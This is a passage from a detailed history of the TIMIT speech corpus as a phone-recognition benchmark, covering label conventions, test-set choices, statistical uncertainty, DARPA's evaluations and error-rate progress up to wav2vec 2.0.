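Real systems gain less from folding, but the gain is still large. Robinson and Fallside (1990), in *Phoneme Recognition from the TIMIT Database Using Recurrent Error Propagation Networks*, reported an accuracy of 62.5% on all 61 labels and 68.9% on 39. Lamel and Gauvain (1993), in *High performance speaker-independent phone recognition using CDHMM*, reported 67.2% and 73.4% for their hidden Markov system. In both cases, folding removed between a sixth and a fifth of the errors. Lamel and Gauvain's extra six points came only from relabelling the recogniser's output.

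### Different sets of 39

A paper that reports results on "39 phones" may still not have used Lee and Hon's classes. MIT's version, which Halberstadt attributes to Lee and Hon, groups the glottal stop with the silences. Halberstadt and Glass (1998), in *Heterogeneous Measurements and Multiple Classifiers for Speech Recognition*, ignored glottal stops in one kind of test and kept them in another. The core set has 118 glottal stops, which make up 1.6% of its labels, and a new record on TIMIT could improve on the old one by less than that.

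A group at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic made a bigger change. They merged each closure with its release, so bcl b became a single b. Lee and Hon would have had a silence followed by a b. The Brno method also gave 39 classes. In 2007, Siniscalchi, Schwarz and Lee combined the Brno recogniser with a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology in *High-Accuracy Phone Recognition by Combining High-Performance Lattice Generation and Knowledge Based Rescoring*. They reported a PER of 19.78%, which they believed was the lowest yet on TIMIT.

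According to Lopes and Perdigão, a 2011 paper by Mohamed and colleagues argued that the Brno results would probably have been worse on the standard classes. Lopes and Perdigão also noticed that only 87% of the bcl labels in TIMIT have a b after them. The rest come before something else, such as a t or a vowel, and the Brno papers don't make clear what happened to those labels.

The Brno merging could make the test harder or easier. Suppose a recogniser makes 1,443 errors on the 7,215 core phones, a PER of 20%. If merging removed 800 silences that the recogniser had got right, and changed nothing else, the same errors would be spread over 6,415 phones and the PER would rise to 22.5%. But merging could also reduce errors, because a merged stop lasts longer than a bare release and the recogniser can no longer miss or add a short release separately. Lopes and Perdigão mention no experiment that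 scored one system both ways, which would have shown which effect is larger.

Researchers seem to have disagreed about which results counted. Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010), in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, described a PER of 20.5% as better than every published result on TIMIT for speakers outside the training data. That is true only if one leaves out the 19.78% that Siniscalchi and colleagues reported three years earlier. They used different classes, which may have been a good reason to leave it out, but a reader who saw only the two abstracts would be puzzled.

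The number of classes isn't a reliable guide to how hard a test is, either. Robinson and Fallside also scored 71.2% on a set of 50 phones, according to Lopes and Perdigão. This was higher than any result they reported on 39 phones.

### Easier tasks on the same recordings

Some TIMIT scores measure tasks other than phone recognition. In phone recognition, the program receives a recorded sentence and has to work out how many phones it contains and what they are. In phone classification, it also receives the correct start and end of each phone and only has to name the phone, so insertions and deletions can't happen. In segmentation, it receives the correct phones in order and only has to find their boundaries, as MIT's CASPAR program did when TIMIT was being labelled. The Edinburgh lecture *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling 2* adds frame classification, where a neural network names the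 phone in each short slice of sound.

Lopes and Perdigão put the best results in 2011 at about 79% for recognition, 83% for classification and 93% for segmentation. The segmentation figure isn't really comparable with the other two, because it is the share of boundaries within 20 milliseconds of the hand-placed ones.

Halberstadt and Glass tested related systems on classification and recognition, using the core set and the 39 classes. The error rate was 18.3% in classification and 24.4% in recognition, even though the recognition models took neighbouring phones into account and the classification models did not. Substitutions made up 14.7 of the 24.4 points, and insertions and deletions made up the other 9.7. Lopes and Perdigão call classification an "artificial but instructive" problem. That seems fair, because it shows how well a model separates the sounds, but people speaking to a machine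 don't supply the boundaries between them.

### How small a difference the core set can show

A test on 24 speakers is a sample, and another 24 people would have given a somewhat different score. The simplest way to estimate the size of this effect is to treat each phone as an independent trial that the recogniser gets wrong with probability p. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured rate, is then

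√( p(1 − p) / N ).

With p = 0.20 and N = 7,215, the standard error is about 0.47 points, so the measured PER would usually fall within 0.9 points of the true one. The formula is only approximate because insertions have no phone of their own in the reference. The complete test set has about 50,750 phones, excluding glottal stops, which lowers the standard error to 0.18 points.

These figures are too optimistic because errors are not independent. All of one person's phones come from the same voice and accent, so a recogniser that handles that voice badly will do badly on all eight of the person's sentences. *Preliminary results on speaker-dependent variation in the TIMIT database* (Byrd, 1992) found that pronunciation in the corpus varies with the speaker's sex and dialect region, so we should expect errors to cluster somewhat by speaker. Suppose the true error rate has a standard deviation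 of 3 points across speakers. With 24 speakers, this variation alone adds a standard error of 3/√24, or 0.61 points, which brings the combined standard error to about 0.8. Adding more sentences from the same people would hardly reduce this error.

Comparing two systems is harder still if all one has is their published scores. Even with independent errors, chance affects both scores, and two core results near 20% have to differ by about 1.3 points before the gap is convincing at the usual 95% level. Halberstadt and Glass compared their recogniser with the best earlier results on the core set:

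| System | PER on the core set | Improvement on the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Lamel and Gauvain, hidden Markov models | 27.1% | |
| Robinson, recurrent neural network | 26.1% | 1.0 |
| Ming and Smith, Bayesian triphone models | 25.6% | 0.5 |
| Chang, near-miss models | 25.5% | 0.1 |
| Halberstadt and Glass, combined classifiers | 24.4% | 1.1 |

The step of 0.1 points is about seven phones out of more than 7,000. By this standard, no single step is large enough to be convincing, but the whole drop from 27.1% to 24.4% is. Neither this table nor the much longer one in Lopes and Perdigão gives margins of error, although Robinson and Fallside had already given a margin of 0.4 points with each of their accuracy figures in 1990.

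There is some doubt about which test set the first row's result comes from. Lopes and Perdigão list the same result, as an accuracy of 72.9%, under the complete test set, but Lamel and Gauvain's abstract gives 73.4%. Most likely, the two figures come from the two test sets and Lopes and Perdigão mixed them up.

Researchers can detect much smaller differences if they have both systems' output. Both systems are tested on the same recordings, and both are likely to get a mumbled vowel wrong. Shared errors don't show which system is better, so only the phones that exactly one system gets wrong matter. Suppose system A makes 1,443 errors on the core set (20%) and system B makes 1,371 (19%), a difference of 72. If they share 1,200 errors, 243 are A's alone and 171 are B's alone. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √(243 + 171), or 20 phones, so a gap of 72 is very unlikely to be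 chance. If the errors were unrelated, the systems would share only about 274. The standard error would then be about 48, and the same gap could easily be chance.

This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which Halberstadt used to compare people's performance in a listening experiment. For recognition, comparing the two systems' error counts speaker by speaker would be safer, because insertions don't correspond to any single phone and errors cluster. Both methods require the full output of both systems, which a published PER doesn't supply. A half-point improvement on TIMIT may well have been real, but a reader with only the two percentages couldn't tell.

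Training also adds variation. Many methods start from random values, so the same design trained twice can give two different scores. Halberstadt trained one set of classifiers five times to see how much the results varied, and combined four training runs in the final systems. The standard errors given here don't include this variation, because they are calculated as if the trained recogniser were fixed.

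### When the labels are wrong

More test speakers would reduce the effect of chance, but they wouldn't correct the labels. SRI's phoneticians had disagreed with MIT's on 5–10% of typical sounds in the two dialect sentences. Folding removes some of these disputes. Lamel said people would go on arguing about the vowels aa, ao and ow, and about iy and ih. Aa and ao now count as one, but iy and ih are still separate.

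Other labels depend on conventions that Lamel described in the manual. In English, a "z" often loses its buzz and sounds like an "s". Lamel kept the z label if the vocal cords vibrated for part of the sound, the sound was short, or the vowel before it was long. In words like "can't", the "n" may survive only as a nasal quality in the vowel. If Lamel could hear an "n" but not find one in the signal, she gave the n label to the last one or two vibrations of the vowel. A recogniser trained on TIMIT can improve its score by learning these conventions.

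Halberstadt found labels that look wrong, or at least doubtful. Seven people listened to 490 stop consonants from TIMIT, chosen partly by how well automatic systems had identified them. In "he paused then", the end of "paused" is labeled "d", but both the listeners and the machines identified a "t", and the picture of the sound supports them. In "heating", the label is "t", but the listeners heard something closer to a "d". One speaker apparently began "combine" with a sound closer to a "t" than a "k".

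The problem is worse for vowels than for stops. Halberstadt cites a study by Cole in which listeners chose among 16 vowels and agreed with the TIMIT label only 65.9% of the time. Machines scored between 64% and 68.9% on a similar task. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different recordings, one of the 16 vowels was different, and the listeners were still improving during the test. The similar scores also don't show that machines recognized vowels as well as people did, because the machines had trained on thousands of MIT's decisions and so were more likely to match its transcribers' labels.

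People identified stops much more accurately than machines did. Lamel played listeners fragments of three or four phones, too short to reveal the word, and Halberstadt later ran a classifier on the same fragments. For a stop between two vowels, the listeners' error rate was 3.4% and the classifier's was 11.3%. When a sound like "s" came before the stop, the rates were 12.2% and 32.9%. So at the end of the 1990s, disagreement over labels could not explain most of the machines' errors on stops, though it might have explained many of their errors on vowels.

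Very short sounds cause a different problem. Lopes and Perdigão cite a finding by Räsänen and colleagues that 21.9% of TIMIT's boundaries are less than 40 milliseconds apart. Most recognisers take a slice every 10 milliseconds, so a phone that short gets fewer than four slices. A typical hidden Markov model has three states for each phone, and each state takes up at least one slice, so the model can't easily fit a phone shorter than 30 milliseconds. The release of the "d" in "dark", in the sentence about the greasy wash water, lasts 26 milliseconds. A recogniser will tend to skip sounds like this, and each one it skips counts as a deletion. Lopes and Perdigão thought that this might be lowering scores, but they expected researchers to keep using the test sets because of the long tradition of comparing systems on them.

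## How TIMIT became the standard test and how DARPA's official tests differed

Laboratories adopted TIMIT because it suited the experiments they wanted to do, and kept using it partly because so many others had used it. Nobody required them to test on it, and DARPA's main contests used other recordings.

### Why laboratories chose TIMIT

The corpus was cheap and easy to use. NIST formatted the 1990 disc to an international standard, so both personal computers and mainframes could read it. Garofolo and colleagues write that the disc also included a pronouncing dictionary and free code for handling the sound files. In 1993 TIMIT was among the first titles in the catalogue of the Linguistic Data Consortium, a body at the University of Pennsylvania that distributes language data. ISLRN's *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (2014), an entry in a register of language resources, gives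 the price for non-members as $250. According to the consortium's *Classic Corpora in LDC’s Catalog*, TIMIT is still one of the ten corpora it distributes most and may be the most widely used speech database of all. The consortium has an interest in promoting a corpus it sells, but it also has the order records.

Lopes and Perdigão think that phone researchers chose TIMIT mainly for its hand-made labels, because few other collections had labels for individual phones. A phonetician had listened to every sentence in TIMIT. A laboratory with ordinary transcripts could look up each word in a dictionary and use the listed sounds as its reference, but a dictionary can't show how a particular speaker ran two words together. Researchers could still work on phones without TIMIT. In 1993 Lamel and Gauvain reported phone accuracies on three collections, including 74.4% on sentences from the *Wall Street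 Journal*, and some of their training speech was transcribed only in ordinary spelling.

Phone recognition also let researchers study sounds with less help from the words around them. Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen later measured how large that help can be. According to *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a January 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, they kept the same models of sounds and changed only the language model, which estimates how likely each word is to come next. When the language model took account of the two previous words, the word error rate was 5.1%. When they removed it, so that each of about 5,000 words was equally likely everywhere, the rate was 69.2%. A better word error rate may therefore come entirely from better guesses about the text.

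Phones also follow each other in partly predictable patterns, so a phone score only partly avoids this problem. Kai-Fu Lee and Hsiao-Wuen Hon's first TIMIT results ranged from 58.8% to 73.8%, depending on which sound and language models they used. But a phone recogniser can't use a list of known words.

TIMIT's size was another advantage. Lopes and Perdigão write that researchers could finish a complete experiment on it fairly quickly and still had enough speech to show what a system could do. The usual training set has 3,696 sentences. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, describes two sets of training material for that year's newspaper test, each with about 30,000 utterances. (DARPA was called ARPA at the time.) Researchers who wanted to try many ideas on the computers of the early 1990s had good reason to prefer TIMIT.

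### How researchers settled on a test set

In 1989, Lee and Hon wrote that future researchers could use their results as benchmarks because the results came from "a standard database". The prototype TIMIT disc had come out only a few months earlier, so they were mostly hoping that TIMIT would become a standard.

Later researchers adopted Lee and Hon's 39 sound classes but did not use their test sentences for long. Lee and Hon had used 160 sentences from an early test set, and NIST's 1990 disc divided the data into new training and test sets. Other laboratories used their own divisions. *Speaker Independent Phonetic Transcription of Fluent Speech for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989), from Bell Laboratories, reports a model trained on 3,020 TIMIT sentences. Robinson and Fallside responded to NIST's change by reporting two scores, one on Lee and Hon's 160 sentences and one on NIST's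 complete test set. Steve Young also tested on 160 sentences in 1992, but he picked them at random from the test set instead of using Lee and Hon's selection.

Lopes and Perdigão record which sentences researchers used for the systems they consider milestones:

| Test sentences | Where they came from | Years of the systems |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | Lee and Hon's test set | 1989, 1991 |
| 160 | Random choice from the test set | 1992 |
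| 192 | Core test set | 1994, 1998, 2007, 2008, 2009, 2010, 2011 |
| 944 | Complete set without the 50 development speakers | 2008 |
| 1,152 | Complete set without the core set | 2003 |
| 1,344 | Complete test set | 1991, 1993, 1994, 2006, 2007 |
| 1,680 | Complete set plus its speakers' dialect sentences | 2009 |

The choice affected the score. Robinson's 1994 neural network was 75.0% accurate on the complete set and 73.9% on the core set. Morris and Fosler-Lussier's 2008 system scored 71.5% on 944 sentences and 70.7% on the core set. Hifny and Renals's 2009 results had the largest gap, with 77.0% on the complete set with the dialect sentences and 73.4% on the core set. If Hifny and Renals also trained on the dialect sentences, their training data included the same words spoken by hundreds of other people.

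The core set was harder in all three comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The best core-set results that Halberstadt and Glass compared in 1998 each differed from the next by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. A researcher who compared a new score on the complete set with someone else's score on the core set could easily have reported an improvement that didn't exist.

TIMIT therefore became locked in gradually. Lock-in means that people keep a standard because they couldn't compare their results with earlier ones if they left it. By the early 1990s, researchers had agreed on the recordings and mostly on the 39 classes, but they kept using different test sentences for more than fifteen years afterward. The last two systems in Lopes and Perdigão's list, from 2010 and 2011, were tested on the core set. Free software such as Kaldi probably helped researchers settle on the same test sentences, because running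 a ready-made script was easier than choosing how to divide the data.

By then, researchers who disliked TIMIT could use larger or more natural recordings, but readers would have no earlier scores to compare with theirs. Orr and Kang describe a similar problem in image research, based partly on an ethnographer's account of a team building a new dataset. People who make a better dataset often have to present it alongside the old one, and it often ends up as a supplement. Most researchers would find it simpler to report a TIMIT score, which gave the next group one more result to compare with.

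### New uses for the recordings

TIMIT's files also identify each speaker and give their sex and dialect region, which let researchers use the recordings for other tasks, such as speaker recognition (working out who is talking). TIMIT is probably an easy test of this because everyone used the same kind of microphone in the same booth, whereas a bank that checks its callers' voices has to cope with different telephones and noisy rooms. The Linguistic Data Consortium has also copied TIMIT's design for new collections, including two in Mandarin and two of learners' English.

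Brain researchers have since used the recordings too. For *LibriBrain100*, Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) played TIMIT to one person at Oxford while recording that person's brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. The TIMIT part of the dataset lasts 5.3 hours, nearly the length of the corpus. The same person also listened to about 75 hours of other speech, mostly Sherlock Holmes stories. The researchers want to identify the words a person is hearing from brain signals, in the hope of eventually restoring communication to people with severe paralysis. They chose TIMIT because its sentences cover a wide range of sounds and earlier researchers had used it in studies with electrodes inside the brain.

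Mantegna and colleagues also kept the 192 core sentences as their test set, "for comparability", and took the 50 development speakers from Kaldi's script. It's not obvious which earlier scores this makes comparable. Their own experiments test whether a program can identify words from a list of 50, so the results can't be compared with phone error rates. NIST chose the 24 core speakers to test whether a recogniser could cope with unfamiliar voices. An unfamiliar brain is a harder problem for a brain decoder, and this split can't test that because only one person listened to TIMIT. Still, they needed to divide the data somehow, and this split saves later users from inventing their own.

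### Dataset reuse in other fields

TIMIT might have been unusual, but Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers reuse datasets more generally in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used records from Papers With Code, a website where researchers list papers, datasets and results, and looked at 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and image generation. To measure how concentrated dataset use was, they analyzed 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers, and they followed the trend from 2015 to 2020.

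They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Suppose that researchers on one task use n datasets, that xᵢ is the number of times they use dataset i, and that x̄ is the average number of uses. Then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct a bias in small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, suppose a task has four datasets and papers use them 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences add up to 360 and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so G is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction.

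By 2020, the median task also had a coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for each task's size and age. The rise was smaller and less certain for language-processing tasks.

Researchers also often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of the papers' dataset uses. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language processing. In image generation, researchers tested on data made for that task in just 7.5% of papers. In the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for that task, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones. Across the whole website, datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

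Researchers may concentrate on a few datasets because those are the best ones, so high concentration doesn't prove lock-in. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, and that some data, such as medical records, are available to only a few institutions. Quality alone is a weaker explanation for borrowing. If a task has its own datasets and researchers mostly use ones made for other tasks, the borrowed datasets' fame and earlier results probably influence the choice. The website's coverage is thin before 2015, so the figures can't show how speech researchers behaved in the 1990s, but they do suggest that TIMIT's history was fairly ordinary.

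### Resource Management and the first official tests

DARPA's official contests, by contrast, mostly measured word recognition, and NIST supplied different test sentences each round. The first task was Resource Management, in which people read aloud questions and commands about naval ships. The sentences used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) explains that the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, chose the test sentences and sent them to the laboratories with a standard scoring program. The laboratories then ran their own systems. For June 1988, the Bureau picked 300 sentences, from 12 speakers, that nobody had yet used in a test. It also held back other evaluation recordings for later rounds and released some of them in February and October 1989.

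The early rounds were a little improvised. For October 1987, the bureau reused 40 sentences from the March test because BBN, one of the contractors, had made mistakes on them. This was meant to show whether systems had improved, but nobody finished the analysis. Eight of the 12 speakers in the June 1988 test also appeared in recordings that some laboratories might have trained on, so researchers agreed on a standard list of 72 training speakers that excluded them. Pallett regretted taking each person's sentences in the order they had recorded them, since people tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually towards the end.

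In the two 1987 rounds, people also spoke to the systems in person, to check whether the recordings were a fair guide to live use. Error rates were similar for live and recorded speakers. But the systems took about ten times as long to respond as the sentence took to say, and the visits took a lot of organising. DARPA's researchers dropped the live tests in 1988.

Even with a shared scoring program, the laboratories had to agree on what counted as a word. BBN's system treated "San Diego" as two words, while the official list treated it as one. Carnegie Mellon's output could include "CITRUS-1", which stood for one pronunciation of "citrus". The bureau settled such cases with a single official spelling for each word.

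The program then lined up the output with the correct words, much as a TIMIT scoring program lines up phones. Pallett reports a flaw in this method that a researcher named Hunt had found. The program picks the alignment with the lowest penalty, so it sometimes matches words that agree only by chance. In one of Hunt's simulations, a very bad recogniser missed 26.9% of the words, but the program counted only 0.16% as missing. The effect was tiny for the best systems of 1987, and it is smaller when sentences are short and the vocabulary is large. TIMIT's sentences are long, with about 38 labels in a typical core sentence, and it has only 39 classes, so its phone error rates are probably a little too low.

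New test sentences made it harder to follow progress. Lee, Hon and Hwang, in *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System*, reported that Carnegie Mellon's recogniser got 96% of the words right on Resource Management with a grammar and 82% without one. The grammar narrowed the choice at each point to the equivalent of about 60 equally likely words. Huang, Alleva and colleagues, in *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition*, later tested an improved version on the June 1990 sentences. They had reduced its errors significantly, but the error rates were 4.3% with the grammar and 19.9% without it, slightly worse than the earlier 4% and 18%. The new sentences were probably harder. To measure the improvement, the researchers would have had to run both versions on the same test.

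### Harder speech, new tests

As error rates fell, DARPA moved on to harder speech. NIST's chart of the results, in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, covers tasks from Resource Management to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. The dates for the last two rows here come from NIST's *Benchmark Tests*.

| Task | Speech | Official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read sentences, about 1,000 words | From 1987 |
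| Air travel | Spontaneous questions to a flight database | From 1990 |
| Wall Street Journal | Read newspaper sentences, 5,000 words or more | From 1992 |
| Broadcast news | Radio and television | 1996–1999 |
| Switchboard and other calls | Telephone conversations | 1997–2001 |

In the air travel test, people asked about flights in their own words, and NIST scored both the words the systems recognised and the answers they gave. At first, a wrong answer counted twice as much against a system as no answer. DARPA's programme manager dropped this rule for 1993. Pallett and colleagues noticed that the systems then rarely declined to answer, so the scoring rule had affected how developers built them.

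The 1993 air travel test also had newly collected questions and a larger database, with 46 cities. The best error rate for spoken questions rose from 11.0% to 13.2%, which by itself would have given the impression that the technology was getting worse. The rate fell from 10.2% to 8.9% for questions that made sense on their own, but rose from 12.5% to 17.5% for questions that depended on an earlier part of the conversation. Questions of this second kind made up a third of the new test, compared with a quarter of the old one. Pallett and colleagues suggest that the new ones were harder, partly because some questions that the old rules would have excluded now counted as answerable.

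According to *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, the newspaper test began with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. In 1993 it had a compulsory part, called the hub, for which everyone had to use the same training recordings and language model. Optional parts, called spokes, each tested a particular difficulty, such as non-native speakers, an unfamiliar microphone or background music. Even in this official contest, most of the effort went into the basic task. Nine sites entered the larger of the two hub tests, but only one to three entered a typical spoke.

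The lowest error rate in that hub test came from LIMSI, a French laboratory whose team included Lori Lamel, one of TIMIT's designers. NIST tested the differences for statistical significance and found that LIMSI's lead over a Cambridge University system could have been due to chance. The test had only ten speakers, fewer than TIMIT's core set. Three of them spoke much faster than the others, at 165 to 175 words a minute, and the systems had unusually high error rates on their speech. Pallett and colleagues acknowledged that a larger test would have been more informative. Fresh recordings keep researchers from gaining an advantage by tuning their systems to old ones, but results from a small sample are still uncertain.

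Broadcast news was harder still, and NIST listed spontaneous speech, non-native speakers, background noise and music among its difficulties. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest word error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before. NIST also began giving systems continuous broadcasts that had not been cut into sections, according to Deshmukh and Ganapathiraju, who reported on a DARPA workshop in 1998. People at the workshop complained that word error rate was too simple a measure, because the programme was becoming more interested in understanding speech and finding information in it.

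Telephone conversations were the hardest of all, and the best system in NIST's English test in autumn 1997 still got about 45% of the words wrong. NIST also kept a record of corrections. In April 2000, after the first results of that spring's telephone test were out, BBN's system turned out to have a bug. NIST (2000) kept the faulty run in the results under the name "bbn1-bug" and listed the corrected run separately. A laboratory that found a bug while testing on TIMIT could rerun the test without readers ever knowing. In 2002 NIST began a new series, the *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, which covered both broadcasts and telephone conversations.

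Researchers could use TIMIT whenever they liked, and its test sentences stayed the same. Core-set scores from 1994 and 2011 are therefore easier to compare than official scores from different years. But every laboratory already had the answers, so researchers could tune a system to the test. They had much less chance to do this in the official contests, because they didn't have the sentences in advance.

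That protection ended once a contest was over and researchers had copies of the sentences. Lee and Chen's experiment with language models used an official November 1992 test set of newspaper sentences. Researchers were still testing on it about twenty years later, as they were on TIMIT.

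## What TIMIT scores showed from 1989 to the present

In 1989 a leading phone recogniser got about a third of TIMIT's phones wrong, and by 2021 the lowest published error rates were about 8%. Most of the improvement came in the first five years and after about 2009, and scores hardly changed in between. The systems with the lowest error rates also learned from hundreds or thousands of hours of other speech, so their scores are weaker evidence of which method is better.

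### Two decades of results

Lopes and Perdigão list the main results up to 2011. In this selection, every row after Lee and Hon's gives a result on the 192 sentences of the core set.

| Year | System | Method | Test set | Accuracy | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Lee and Hon | Hidden Markov models | 160 sentences | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| 1994 | Robinson | Recurrent neural network | Core | 73.9% | 26.1% |
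| 1998 | Halberstadt and Glass | Combined classifiers | Core | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| 2007 | Deng and Yu | Hidden trajectory models | Core | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| 2009 | Hifny and Renals | Conditional random fields | Core | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| 2010 | Mohamed and Hinton | Boltzmann machines | Core | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| 2011 | Mohamed and colleagues | Deep belief network | Core | 79.3% | 20.7% |

Lee and Hon used 1,450 small hidden Markov models, because they modeled each phone separately for every phone that might follow it. Their program matched every slice of sound to lists of 256 typical patterns and also used the probability that one phone follows another.

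Robinson used a recurrent neural network to estimate which phone was being spoken in each slice of sound. The network fed some of its output back into itself at the next slice, so each estimate could depend on earlier slices. A hidden Markov model then turned the estimates into a sequence of phones.

Halberstadt and Glass trained separate classifiers on different measurements of each sound and combined their scores. An analysis of 10 milliseconds of sound shows precisely when a consonant starts, while an analysis of 30 milliseconds gives a clearer picture of its frequencies. Most systems used a single compromise between the two. Five classifiers that examined the boundaries between sounds had an average PER of 27.1% individually, and combining them gave a PER of 24.9%.

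Mohamed and colleagues went back to neural networks, this time with many layers. They first trained the layers to model patterns in speech without phone labels, then trained the whole network to identify phones.

Scores in the middle of the table barely change. Hifny and Renals scored slightly lower in 2009 than Robinson had on the same sentences fifteen years earlier. The best result before 2010 was only 1.7 points above Robinson's, which isn't much more than chance could produce on so few speakers. But systems can improve in useful ways without scoring higher. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) reports a PER of 24.6% from a single recurrent network. That roughly matched the best systems of the time, which had to combine several classifiers.

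### The 80% forecast

Lopes and Perdigão looked at this curve in 2011 and wrote that "an upper bound of about 80% for accuracy will be hard to beat", though they admitted that it was hard to extrapolate from their graph. They suspected that researchers had already extracted most of the useful information from the sound itself, and suggested that a breakthrough might need knowledge of syntax or word meanings.

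Two groups had already reached 80% accuracy. Siniscalchi and colleagues reported a PER of 19.78% in 2007, which is an accuracy of 80.2%, although they tested on all 168 test speakers and used Brno's unusual sound classes. Lopes and Perdigão list the accuracy as 79.04%. Sainath, Ramabhadran and Picheny reported a PER of 20.0% on the core set with the usual 39 classes in *An Exploration of Large Vocabulary Tools for Small Vocabulary Phonetic Recognition*, an IBM paper that probably dates from 2009. Lopes and Perdigão leave this result out.

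IBM's researchers reached a PER of 20.0% by borrowing methods from their word recogniser. Their ordinary hidden Markov system had a PER of 25.6%. Adapting it to each speaker's voice, for example to the length of their vocal tract, lowered this to 22.7%. Discriminative training, which adjusts a model to separate the right answer from likely wrong ones, lowered it to 20.4%, and a last round of adaptation produced the final figure. Because the system adapted to the test speakers, its score is arguably not comparable with those of systems that didn't, which might be why the survey omits it. Still, most of the improvement came from techniques already routine in large-vocabulary work, so TIMIT research had fallen behind on some of them.

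In *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves, Mohamed and Hinton reported a PER of 17.7% on the core set, or 82.3% accuracy. Their networks used long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which can keep information over many slices. The networks had several layers of these cells and processed each sentence both forwards and backwards.

They also changed the training. Neural recognisers usually needed training data that marked which phone each slice belonged to. Graves and colleagues used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which needs only the phones in order. At each slice t, the network gives a probability to every phone and to a blank, which means no output. The probability of a phone sequence z, given the sound x, is

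P(z | x) = Σₐ Πₜ P(aₜ | x),

where the sum covers every way, a, of spreading z over the slices. With three slices and the phones sh iy, there are five ways: sh sh iy, sh iy iy, blank sh iy, sh blank iy, and sh iy blank. Training adjusts the network to raise the total. It therefore made no use of TIMIT's hand-checked start and end times.

With CTC, going from one layer to five cut the PER from 23.9% to 18.4%. The design of the units mattered even more than depth. Among three-layer networks with about the same number of weights, the PER was 37.6% with ordinary units, 19.6% with LSTM cells that ran only forwards, and 18.6% with LSTM cells that ran both ways. The record of 17.7% came from adding a second network that predicted each phone from the ones before it. Graves and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller of these differences might be luck.

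The forecast was wrong about the source of progress as well as the number. The five-layer CTC network was 81.6% accurate without a dictionary, a grammar or a separate model of which phones follow which. It may have learned some of those patterns from the training sentences, as Graves and colleagues suspected, but it had no information about meaning. Evidently the sound contained more useful information than researchers had got from it in the previous fifteen years.

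IBM's researchers had named another possible limit, a human error rate of about 15%. Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka (2018) got just below it in *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task*, with an average PER of 14.84% on the core set over ten runs of a group of recurrent networks. But the 15% comes from a 1979 experiment, years before TIMIT existed, in which people identified sounds by looking at spectrograms rather than listening, so the result doesn't show that machines had overtaken people.

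### Speech from outside TIMIT

Researchers trained every system up to this point on roughly the same few hours of speech, so the systems are comparable in that important respect. That changed when researchers began to pre-train networks on large collections of recordings without phone labels. *vq-wav2vec* (2019) reports a PER of 11.64% after pre-training on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports 8.3%.

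Baevski and colleagues hid about half of each recording from the main part of the network, in stretches that averaged 299 milliseconds. For each hidden slice, the network had to pick the correct code for the missing sound from a set that also contained 100 wrong codes, taken from elsewhere in the same recording. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log [ exp(sim(c, q) / κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃) / κ) ].

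Here c is the network's output for the hidden slice, q is the correct code, and the sum covers all 101 candidates q̃. The function sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are, and κ is a constant set at 0.1. A network that scored all the candidates equally would have a loss of log 101, about 4.6. To do better, it has to learn how speech sounds usually fit together, which requires no labels. The full loss has a second term that encourages the network to use all of its codes. The researchers then added an output layer and trained the network on TIMIT's labelled sentences.

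LibriSpeech has 960 hours of speech, about 300 times as much as TIMIT's usual training set. Ravanelli, Parcollet and colleagues (2021), in *SpeechBrain*, which describes a free speech toolkit, give a rough idea of how much the outside speech helped. Their best system had a PER of 13.8% when trained only on TIMIT and 8.04% with a pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 network, which is 42% fewer errors. However, the second system was also much larger, with about 318 million weights compared with 10 million. It is also unclear how much speech was used to pre-train it. Ravanelli and colleagues say they used the same pre-training data as the earlier 8.3% result, but they name Libri-Light, a far larger collection than LibriSpeech.

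Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models*. Pre-training the same network on newspaper sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* collection lowered its PER from 15.8% to 12.3%. In their systems generally, errors on consonants fell by about 30%, but errors on vowels fell by only about 10%. They suggest this is because vowels vary a lot between people, and the newspaper collection has 284 speakers while TIMIT has 630.

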